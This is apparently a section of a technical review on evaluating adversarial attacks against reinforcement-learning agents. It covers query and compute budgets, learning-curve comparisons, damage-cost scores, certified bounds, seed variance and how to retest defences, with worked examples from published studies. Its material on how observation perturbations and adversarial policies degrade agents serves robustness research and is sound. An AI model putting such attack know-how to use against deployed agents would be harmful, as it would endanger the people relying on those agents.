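A success rate means little without the query budget. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker succeeds 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 100. Real searches use the results of earlier attempts, so their success rates differ from these, but success also rose steadily with the number of queries allowed in *ReasonBreak*.

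Attacks that work in different ways can be compared by how much compute they use. Schott and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, count forward and backward passes through the network. A fixed pattern needs all its passes in advance, so whether it saves compute depends on how long the attacker uses it. Tekgul and colleagues prepared a pattern for Pong in 36 seconds. It saves little more than a millisecond per observation compared with FGSM, so it takes less total time only after about 28,000 observations. Measuring compute can also give a different impression from counting games. In Go, the ring attack looked much more efficient when measured in games than in compute.

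Time per decision is a limit as well as a measure of efficiency, because a perturbation that arrives late is useless. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image generator to produce false observations. One type of generator takes about 5 seconds per observation and another takes about 0.2 seconds, and the two do similar damage. The paper rules out the slower one for real-time use. Even the faster one would be too slow for a game like Pong at full speed, where the attacker in the study by Tekgul and colleagues had about 16 milliseconds.

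### Two learning curves

An adversary that learns by trial and error has a whole learning curve rather than a single result. Suppose a new attack, A, and the PPO baseline attack have these win rates against the same victim:

| Environment steps | 0 | 5 million | 10 million | 15 million | 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0% | 45% | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| PPO baseline | 0% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 80% |

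One common measure is the number of steps an adversary needs to reach a chosen win rate. By linear interpolation, attack A reaches 50% at about 6.7 million steps, between its data points at 5 and 10 million. The baseline reaches 50% at 11.25 million steps, between its data points at 10 and 15 million.

Another measure is the average win rate over training, which is the area under the win-rate curve divided by the length of training. Attack A averages 22.5%, 52.5%, 61% and 62% in the four intervals, which gives 49.5% overall. The baseline averages 12.5%, 35%, 55% and 72.5%, or 43.75% overall.

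| Measure | Attack A | PPO baseline | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to win 50% | 6.7 million | 11.25 million | A |
| Steps to win 62% | 15 million | 14.25 million | Baseline |
| Steps to win 70% | Not reached | 16.7 million | Baseline |
| Average over 20 million steps | 49.5% | 43.75% | A |
| Final win rate | 62% | 80% | Baseline |

The curves cross at about 14.2 million steps and a win rate of just under 62%. Attack A is more efficient at any lower threshold, and the baseline is more efficient at any higher one. Wu and colleagues compare 11 million steps with 20 million, using a threshold of 50%.

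The average win rate depends on when the researcher stops training. If both win rates stayed constant after 20 million steps, the baseline would have the higher average once training passed about 26.4 million steps.

The comparison also depends on whether efficiency is measured in steps or compute. Suppose attack A trains extra networks, so each of its steps takes twice as much compute as a baseline step. Its 6.7 million steps then use as much compute as 13.3 million baseline steps, and the baseline reaches 50% with less compute.

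The appropriate measure depends on the purpose of the attack. An attacker limited to 8 million steps should choose A, which wins 54% of games by then, compared with 37% for the baseline. A developer who wants to know how badly the agent can fail should give more weight to the final win rate, because the baseline exposes a more serious weakness.

### Scores that combine damage and cost

A single score can combine an attack's damage with the effort it takes, but whoever designs the score must choose how heavily to weight effort. *Less is More* multiplies the collision rate by $e^{-0.05n}$, where $n$ is the average number of perturbations, so an extra perturbation improves the score only if it raises the collision rate by more than about 5% of its current value.

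*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) uses the same score to test a PPO adversary that learns partly by imitating earlier successful attacks. The victims are driving agents, and the adversary may attack at most four times per episode. Against a SAC agent joining a main road from a slip road, it caused collisions in 70.3% of episodes, compared with 69.8% for plain PPO. But it used 2.99 perturbations on average, compared with 2.78 for plain PPO, so it scored 0.605 rather than 0.607. The differences in collision rate and score are both far smaller than the variation between training runs, so neither measure shows which adversary is better.

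In the same task with a TD3 victim, the choice of weight matters more. Plain PPO caused collisions in 65.5% of episodes with 2.51 perturbations. Another method, which rewards the adversary for staying close to the imitated attacks, caused them in 59.7% with 1.59. Plain PPO scores higher with a weight of 0.05, but the other method would score higher with any weight above about 0.10. The score also excludes the resources used in training, such as the 250,000 recorded samples that the imitation methods needed from already trained adversaries.

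WMAttack combines more quantities:

$$U = D + 0.25F - 0.15\log(1 + T) - 0.05V$$

$F$ is the action-flip rate, $T$ is the time needed to test the attack, and $V$ measures how much the results vary between episodes. For long tests, doubling the time lowers $U$ by about 0.10, the same amount $U$ would fall if the attack reduced return by 0.10 less.

This score is suitable for guiding a search that has limited time, but it is a poor measure of how vulnerable an agent is. On Atari, the attacks caused almost the same average fall for IRIS (0.55) and DreamerV2 (0.54), but their utilities were −0.21 and −0.02, mainly because IRIS takes much longer to run. A faster computer would raise both utilities without making either agent more vulnerable.

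### Averaging over perturbation budgets

A result at one perturbation budget can be misleading, because one attack may do more damage at small budgets and another at large ones. Researchers therefore often test several budgets and average the return over the whole range. The normalised area under the curve is

$$\text{AUC-}\epsilon = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}\, J_{\text{clean}}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} J(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

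where $J(\epsilon)$ is the return when the attacker has budget $\epsilon$. A value of 1 means that the attacks did no damage on average, and lower values mean more damage.

*RoAd-RL* uses this measure with budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Suppose an agent's returns at these budgets are 100, 95, 80, 40 and 0. Its AUC is 0.47, but it would be 0.73 if the test stopped at 0.025. The choice of largest budget therefore strongly affects the AUC. The last interval also covers half the range, so the returns at 0.025 and 0.05 count for more than the others.

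The benchmark covers 192 settings: six agents, four attack conditions (FGSM, PGD, the saliency map and no attack) and eight defence conditions, including no defence. The agents are DQN, PPO and SAC agents for a lunar landing task and a motorway task. Each setting was run for 600 episodes, or 115,200 in total. None of the defences involves retraining. They alter each observation before the agent receives it:

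- Smoothing averages the last three observations.
- Feature squeezing rounds each number to one of 16 levels.
- Outlier clipping limits readings that are far from recent ones.
- The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked normal.

The table gives the normalised AUC for four combinations of agent and attack:

| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
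|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Landing, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Motorway, DQN, PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Several defences did more harm than the attacks. With the detector, the DQN lander's score was close to −2.02 under all three attacks, so the detector must have caused most of the damage. A detector that keeps replacing current readings with old ones would make the lander brake at the wrong time. Smoothing was the most reliable defence in the landing task, but it nearly halved the motorway SAC agent's return, which the attacks had not reduced.

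Some of the high scores don't show robustness. The PPO lander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, apparently better than without an attack. It had learned the task badly, with a best average reward of 122.5 compared with 273.4 for DQN, and small perturbations sometimes helped it by accident. The motorway PPO agent scored 1.000 under every attack and every defence, perhaps because it does the same thing whatever it observes.

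*RoAd-RL* limits the size of perturbations using the $\ell_\infty$ norm for agents with discrete actions and the $\ell_2$ norm for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. The motorway observation has 25 numbers, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 allows a change with an $\ell_2$ size of up to 0.25, five times the SAC agents' limit. The SAC agents' apparent robustness may partly reflect this weaker attack. The attacks also compute their gradients through the policy without the defence, so an attacker who took smoothing into account might do more damage.

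### The worst episodes

Average return can hide rare disasters. Suppose one attack leaves 95 of 100 episodes untouched, at 100 points each, and makes the victim crash in the other five, at −100 each. A second attack lowers every episode to 85 points. The second attack looks stronger because it lowers the average return to 85, compared with 90 for the first.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst episodes, where the evaluator chooses what fraction of all episodes to include. For the worst 5%, it is −100 under the first attack and 85 under the second, which reverses the ranking. CVaR suits tasks where one crash is unacceptable, but it needs a lot of data. *RoAd-RL* includes CVaR in its software but reports no results for it. The benchmark has 120 episodes for each setting and budget, so the worst 5% would be only six.

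An alternative that uses every episode is the exponential utility,

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the return and $\beta$ is negative. Bad episodes have more influence as $\beta$ becomes more negative. If the returns in the example are divided by 100 and $\beta = -1$, the utility is 0.72 under the first attack and 0.85 under the second. The first attack is again the more damaging one.

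### Bounds from attacks and from certificates

An attack shows only that the worst case is at least this bad. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that it is no worse than some other value. If $V^*$ is the victim's return under the worst permitted adversary, $\overline{V}$ the lowest return any attack has achieved and $\underline{V}$ the certified return, then

$$\underline{V} \leq V^* \leq \overline{V}$$

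This gives a way to judge an attack without comparing it with other attacks. The fraction of the greatest possible damage that the attack has achieved is at least

$$\frac{J_{\text{clean}} - \overline{V}}{J_{\text{clean}} - \underline{V}}$$

Suppose an agent normally earns 100 points, an attack cuts this to 60, and a certificate guarantees at least 50. The attack has done at least 80% of the possible damage, and a better attack could remove at most 10 more points. If the certificate guarantees only −300, the attack is only known to have done at least 10% of the possible damage. The attack may be weak, or the certificate may be too pessimistic.

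Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate such a bound by following sets of states instead of single ones. For a drone with an unreliable altimeter, the program starts with every reading the adversary could report. It computes a set that contains every thrust the policy could then choose, and another that contains every height and speed the drone could reach. It repeats this until the end of the flight. If the reward is minus the weighted distance from a target state $s^*$, the certified return is

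$$\underline{V} = -\sum_t \gamma^t \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}_t} w^\top |s - s^*|$$

where $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the set of states at step $t$ and $w$ holds the weights. The bound is pessimistic for two reasons. The sets can include states that the drone can't actually reach, and the worst states at different steps may belong to different flights.

Wendl and colleagues' training method penalises the policy when a set of possible observations leads to a large set of possible actions. On four small control tasks, they could verify the resulting agents at perturbation budgets up to nine times larger than for agents trained in other ways. They also trained agents against two attacks from Pattanaik and colleagues, one based on random sampling and the other on gradients. Each agent did better than an ordinary one under the attack it had trained against, but its certified return was no better.

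Wendl and colleagues conclude that training against an attack improves robustness only to that attack. The certified returns don't prove this, because a lower bound can stay the same while the true worst case improves. Part of the advantage of set-based training comes from making the network easier to analyse. In a navigation task, one verification program took 423 seconds to verify a standard agent and 2 seconds to verify a set-trained one, and two of the four programs tested couldn't verify the standard agent. For agents trained against attacks, the gap between the two bounds shows how much remains unknown about their robustness.

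The method also needs an exact model of the physics, and current verification programs can't handle the MuJoCo robots used in most comparisons of observation attacks. Wendl and colleagues could report returns for Hopper only under random noise and the MAD attack, both much weaker than the best learned attacks. Researchers therefore still have to judge a new attack on these robots by comparing it with other attacks.

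Another kind of certificate applies to agents that add random noise to their own observations. The noise partly hides the adversary's changes. If it is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the adversary shifts an observation by an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$, the probability of any outcome changes by at most

$$d = 2\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and average 80 without an attack. With $\epsilon = 0.5\sigma$, $d$ is about 0.20, so the average can't fall below about 60. With $\epsilon = \sigma$, the guarantee drops to 42. With $\epsilon = 4\sigma$, $d$ is 0.95 and the calculation guarantees nothing beyond the minimum possible return.

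Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to the exponential utility. They estimate the certified value from sampled episodes, so it holds with 99% confidence. In landing, pole-balancing and machine-maintenance tasks, the guarantees weakened as the budget grew. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had better guarantees, up to a point. In the maintenance task, these agents repaired the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading was less likely to change their decision. The most cautious agents repaired it too early and lost some of this benefit.

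Li and colleagues did not attack their agents, so the gap between the two bounds is unknown. Their results would also be hard to compare with ordinary observation attacks, for two reasons. First, their budget covers the whole episode instead of each observation. An attack that makes a change of $\ell_2$ size 0.05 at each of 400 steps has a total size of $0.05 \times \sqrt{400} = 1$. If the agent's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, that total is 20 standard deviations, far too large for a useful guarantee. Second, they assume that the adversary alters only the first observation, reasoning that an early change affects everything that follows.

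A developer can also limit the possible damage during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises normal return subject to

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \leq \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy's behaviour under the worst attack and $\pi_k$ is the current policy. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a current return of 5,000, an attack may cost the agent at most 500 points. The true loss is unknown, so the method limits a computable upper bound on it instead. If that bound is much larger than the true loss, the agent may give up normal performance for protection it doesn't need.

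## Comparing attacks fairly across training iterations

Learning curves show which of two attacks is better only if the attack is the only difference between the training runs. For a fair test, researchers train both attacks against the same frozen victim for the same number of environment steps. They repeat each attack with several random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights) and measure the adversaries in separate evaluation games. They also have to decide in advance which adversary from each run they will report.

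### Building the comparison

Suppose a researcher compares a new attack with the PPO baseline over 20 million steps, using eight seeds for each. Every million steps, the researcher saves a copy of each adversary, called a checkpoint, and has it play 1,000 games with its learning switched off. Each point on a method's learning curve is the average win rate of its eight checkpoints at that step. The method's final result is the average at the last step, even if an earlier average was higher.

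The choice of victim can matter more than the choice of attack. In Sumo Humans, Gleave and colleagues attacked three victims with the same method, and their best adversaries won from 45% to 88% of games, depending on the victim. A new attack tested only on the weakest victim could look twice as good as a baseline tested on the strongest.

An unequal or badly chosen step budget can also determine which attack looks stronger. In the earlier example of two crossing curves, attack A leads at 10 million steps and trails at 20 million. Gleave and colleagues' budget of 20 million steps suits PPO, which improved little after that, but a method that learns slowly and eventually performs better might need more steps.

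A result from a single seed, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "an anecdote", can't show whether an attack is better or just had a lucky run.

Separate evaluation games matter because picking the checkpoint with the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose an adversary's true win rate is 50% at each of its last 20 checkpoints, and a researcher tests each one in 50 games. The best of the 20 will appear to win about 63%, but in 1,000 new games it would win about 50%. The researcher can avoid this bias by always reporting the last checkpoint, or by choosing on one set of games and reporting on another. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), which compares learning algorithms over 50 seeds, instead averages each run's last few checkpoints. When it scored only the final checkpoint, the results of its deep Q-networks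 varied more between seeds.

### The 86% and the 50%

Gleave and colleagues report that the PPO baseline attack won 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass. Wu and colleagues ran the same attack on the same published victim, with the same PPO settings and number of steps (20 million), and it won just over 50%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to "the choice of initial states". They seem to mean random seeds, since they describe raising the number of initial states from five to eight and cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) on how sensitive the results are. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves out the important fact that the 86% is for the best of five adversaries and the 50% is an average over eight. If five adversaries won 30%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 86% of their games, the reported win rate would be 86% using the best adversary but 54% using the average.

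Reporting the best adversary is reasonable, because an attacker would use the best one. But if one attack's result is the best of five runs, the other's should be too.

Draws can't explain the gap, because *Imitating Opponent to Win* reports a tie rate of zero throughout training. Its results also suggest that seeds and selection may not fully explain it. It reports that the ordinary blocker won 38% of 1,000 games against the original runner, while Gleave and colleagues report 47%, also over 1,000 games. Both players are published policies that nobody retrained, so training seeds can't account for this difference. At 9 points, it is about four times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Something else must differ, perhaps the version of the simulator or the code that runs the matches. If the later set-up is harder for blockers in general, it may also have lowered the PPO baseline's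 win rate.

Other papers also put the baseline well below 86%. *Imitating Opponent to Win* gives 56%, Jiang and colleagues give 51%, and the results of Guo and colleagues imply 52%. The Safe RL Team's reproduction found 71%.

The published win rates don't show how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from the set-up. Testing Gleave and colleagues' best adversary in Wu and colleagues' version of the game would be one way to find out. If it still won about 86% of its games, the set-up would not explain the gap, but if it won much less, selection alone could not explain it.

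The discrepancy doesn't invalidate Wu and colleagues' comparison, because they ran both attacks the same way and averaged eight runs of each. But the comparison doesn't show that their new method, which won about 60% of games, would outperform the adversary that won 86%. Similarly, *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* describes a success rate of 83.91% in this game as state of the art, although Gleave and colleagues had reported a higher figure four years earlier.

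### Access, tuning and uncounted experience

Wu and colleagues' adversary learns from the victim's observations and actions, which the PPO baseline never uses. This extra information was not enough by itself to beat the baseline, since their adversaries with a constant weight also had it and did no better than the baseline.

Tuning is harder to equalise. Wu and colleagues trained both attacks with the PPO settings that Gleave and colleagues had found by searching on two other robot games. They kept these settings even in Pong, where the victim observes 13 numbers instead of 380 and the best settings may be different. They also tested several options for the new method's own settings, in the same games for which they report results. Most made little difference. For example, making the penalty for changing the victim's observation two, three or four times as heavy had almost no effect. But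 the choice of norm decided whether the method beat the baseline in You Shall Not Pass. A stricter test would choose the norm in one game and report results in another.

Some attack methods include their own search for good settings. Jiang and colleagues' method runs for four "iterations" and tests four candidate reward functions in each, so it needs 16 training runs to produce the final adversary. A fair comparison would give the baseline a similar amount of computing to try 16 combinations of PPO settings.

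Wu and colleagues use "iterations" to mean environment steps. A reader who took their 20 million iterations to be PPO updates of 16,384 steps each would calculate 328 billion environment steps instead of 20 million.

The horizontal axis can also leave out some of the experience an attack uses. Wu and colleagues train their two prediction networks on games that the adversary is already playing, so they add computation but no environment steps. *Imitating Opponent to Win* is less clear about its imitation attack. In one description, the imitator plays its own games against the adversary, in the victim's place, but the summary of the algorithm mentions only games with the real victim. If the imitator does play as many steps as the victim, a point at 10 million victim steps represents 20 million environment steps. An attacker with a private simulator may care only about the victim's steps, because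 only games against the real victim are scarce, but a developer paying for the computing would want to count both.

### How draws change the ranking

*Imitating Opponent to Win* reports wins alone and wins plus draws, both in percent:

| Game and measure | Ordinary opponent | PPO baseline | Guo and colleagues | Imitation | Enhanced imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans, wins | 7 | 22 | 36 | 73 | 72 |
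| Sumo Humans, wins or draws | 7 | 61 | 77 | 88 | 87 |
| Sumo Ants, wins | 39 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sumo Ants, wins or draws | 56 | 41 | 81 | 81 | 80 |

In Sumo Ants, the PPO baseline has the second-highest win rate but comes last when draws count as successes. Gleave and colleagues trained it with a reward that penalizes a draw like a loss, while Guo and colleagues' objective scores a draw higher than a loss. Counting draws as successes gives credit for an outcome that the baseline learned to avoid.

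Counting draws along with wins can reverse a ranking of defences. *Imitating Opponent to Win* tested retrained Sumo Humans victims against the enhanced imitation adversary. A victim retrained against that adversary won 41% of games, and one retrained against the plain imitation adversary won 51%. With draws included, the figures are 91% and 84%, respectively. Reporting wins, draws and losses separately lets readers choose the measure that suits their purpose.

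### One name, two attacks

A baseline with a familiar name may not be the attack its inventors published. The table compares PA-AD as *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced it with the version described in the appendix of *CIVA*:

| | PA-AD as first published | PA-AD in *CIVA*'s appendix |
|---|---|---|
| What reinforcement learning trains | The director | The whole attacker |
| What the trained policy outputs | A direction or target action | The perturbation itself |
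| Size of that output | At most 18 numbers in an Atari game | 12,288 numbers for a 64 × 64 colour image |
| How the attack finds the pixel changes | A gradient step through the victim | Trial and error |

The version of PA-AD in *CIVA* has essentially the same design as SA-RL, which hardly worked on images when PA-AD's inventors tested it. The original PA-AD made a DQN agent lose every point in Pong with a budget of 0.0002. In *CIVA*'s tests, its version lowered a DreamerV3 agent's score by only four points with a budget of 0.094, about 470 times as large. DreamerV3 has a memory and may be harder to attack, so the comparison doesn't prove that the implementation caused the poor result. But *CIVA*'s lead over this version is weak evidence that *CIVA* would beat the original PA-AD.

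Readers can see the difference because *CIVA* describes its baselines in detail. Many papers give only a name and a citation, and even a full description may not match the code. Andam and colleagues found such mismatches in published defences. They also point out that the older code depends on unmaintained versions of the MuJoCo tasks, so a newer study may differ in its simulator as well as its method. Before comparing a new attack with a baseline, researchers can run their copy of the baseline on one of the original victims and check whether it reproduces the published score.

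### Luck in the games and luck in training

If an adversary wins a proportion $p$ of $m$ independent games, the standard error of its measured win rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For 1,000 games at a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%. This interval applies only to one trained adversary, and the same attack method might produce a much better or worse one with another seed.

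Suppose the true win rates of adversaries trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average over $n$ seeds, with $m$ games each, then has a standard error of roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{nm}}$$

With $\sigma = 15$ points and five seeds of 1,000 games each, the standard error is 6.7 points. Playing 10,000 games per seed would leave it at 6.7. Using 20 seeds with 250 games each would halve it to 3.4 with the same total of 5,000 games.

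In Wu and colleagues' results, the win rates of retrained runners varied because of chance in both the games and the training. Against a regular agent, the rates averaged 16.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, in tests of 100 games. Chance in the games would produce a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs.

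The spread between seeds also determines how convincing a 60% to 50% lead is. With eight runs of each attack and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 7.5 points, so it could easily be luck. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the lead is convincing.

### Intervals over seeds

A confidence interval for an attack method should treat each training run as one observation. For the five imaginary runs that won 30%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 86%, the average is 54.2% and the standard deviation is 20.8 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 9.3 points. The normal approximation adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives an interval of 36% to 72%. Student's t distribution allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few runs by replacing 1.96 with 2.78, which widens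 the interval to 28% to 80%.

The bootstrap does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. It draws five results at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and averages them. After doing this thousands of times, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Here that range is about 39% to 71%, the narrowest of the three intervals.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons because it needs few assumptions, but adds that it generally needs more data to give narrow intervals. With very few seeds, a bootstrap interval may be narrow and still miss the true value. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) explains that the method assumes the sample represents the full range of possible results, and five runs may easily miss a rare success or failure. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning,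 tested how often bootstrap intervals contain the true value. It concludes that the intervals need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment, and that reliable experiments would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) describes a method for benchmarks with many tasks. It resamples the runs within each task and calculates an interval for the overall score, which needs far fewer runs per task than an interval for each task. This is little help for measuring how one victim fares in one game, though 100 seeds may still be feasible there. Training one PPO adversary in You Shall Not Pass takes eight hours on four processor cores, so 100 runs would take about 33 days on one four-core machine, or less than four days on ten. The Go attack takes more than 2,000 GPU-days per run, which makes 100 runs infeasible.

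With five to eight runs, the most informative report lists every run's win rate alongside a t interval. If the results fall into two groups because only some adversaries find the weakness, the average describes neither group well, and the share of runs that succeed is more useful. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the Wilson interval for such shares. When all 50 of its seeds succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 92.9% to 100%. By the same formula, five successes out of five would give only 57% to 100%.

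### A new attack for every defence

Gleave and colleagues retrained a runner, which then resisted its old adversary but lost to a new one. Wu and colleagues tested their retrained victims only against the old adversary, so their results don't show whether the victims could resist a new one.

A fair test of a defence repeats the whole attack. The researcher freezes the defended victim and trains new adversaries against it, with the same step budget, number of seeds and rule for choosing the final adversary as for the original victim. If the new learning curve rises later but reaches the same height, the attack takes more training but the weakness remains. If the curve stays lower, the defence has made the attack less successful within that budget. Some new adversaries should start from the old adversary's weights, in case small changes to the known attack are enough, and others from random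 weights, in case the new weakness requires a different strategy.

An attacker also has to tune its settings again for each defence, because the best settings against one are rarely the best against another. To test whether a smaller search would be enough, Andam and colleagues trained Robust Sarsa attacks against PA-ATLA agents with 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly chosen combinations of settings. None did more damage than the best attack from their full grid of 432 combinations, though the larger samples came closer. The full evaluation of six training methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task.

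Each defence has to face the same number of attack attempts, because more attempts tend to find a lower minimum score. Nakanishi and colleagues report using about 70 training runs to find the strongest attacker in one set of tests, and four runs each for SA-RL and PA-AD in another. If the scores under attack followed a normal distribution, the worst of four runs would be about one standard deviation below the average, and the worst of 70 would be about 2.4 below it. A defence tested four times would therefore look stronger than an identical one tested 70 times.

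Averaging over attackers would remove this bias, but it can hide the most important failures. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks. The agent with the best mean and median failed catastrophically under some attacks, while another agent never did. They recommend reporting both the minimum and the average over the most damaging few percent of attackers. Their own minimums may make the defences look somewhat stronger than they are, because they chose each defence's training settings using the same full set of attacks.

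A defence's results vary between training seeds, and its worst case can vary much more than its average. Ahmed trained the better of two defences for grid robots with three seeds. Averaged over the attack settings, 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6% of robots reached their goals. In the worst setting, 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% did. A t interval for the worst-case figure runs from about 62% to 92%. Ahmed also ran the PGD attack from five random starting points instead of one and kept the worst result for each episode, which lowered success by another 3 to 8 percentage points.
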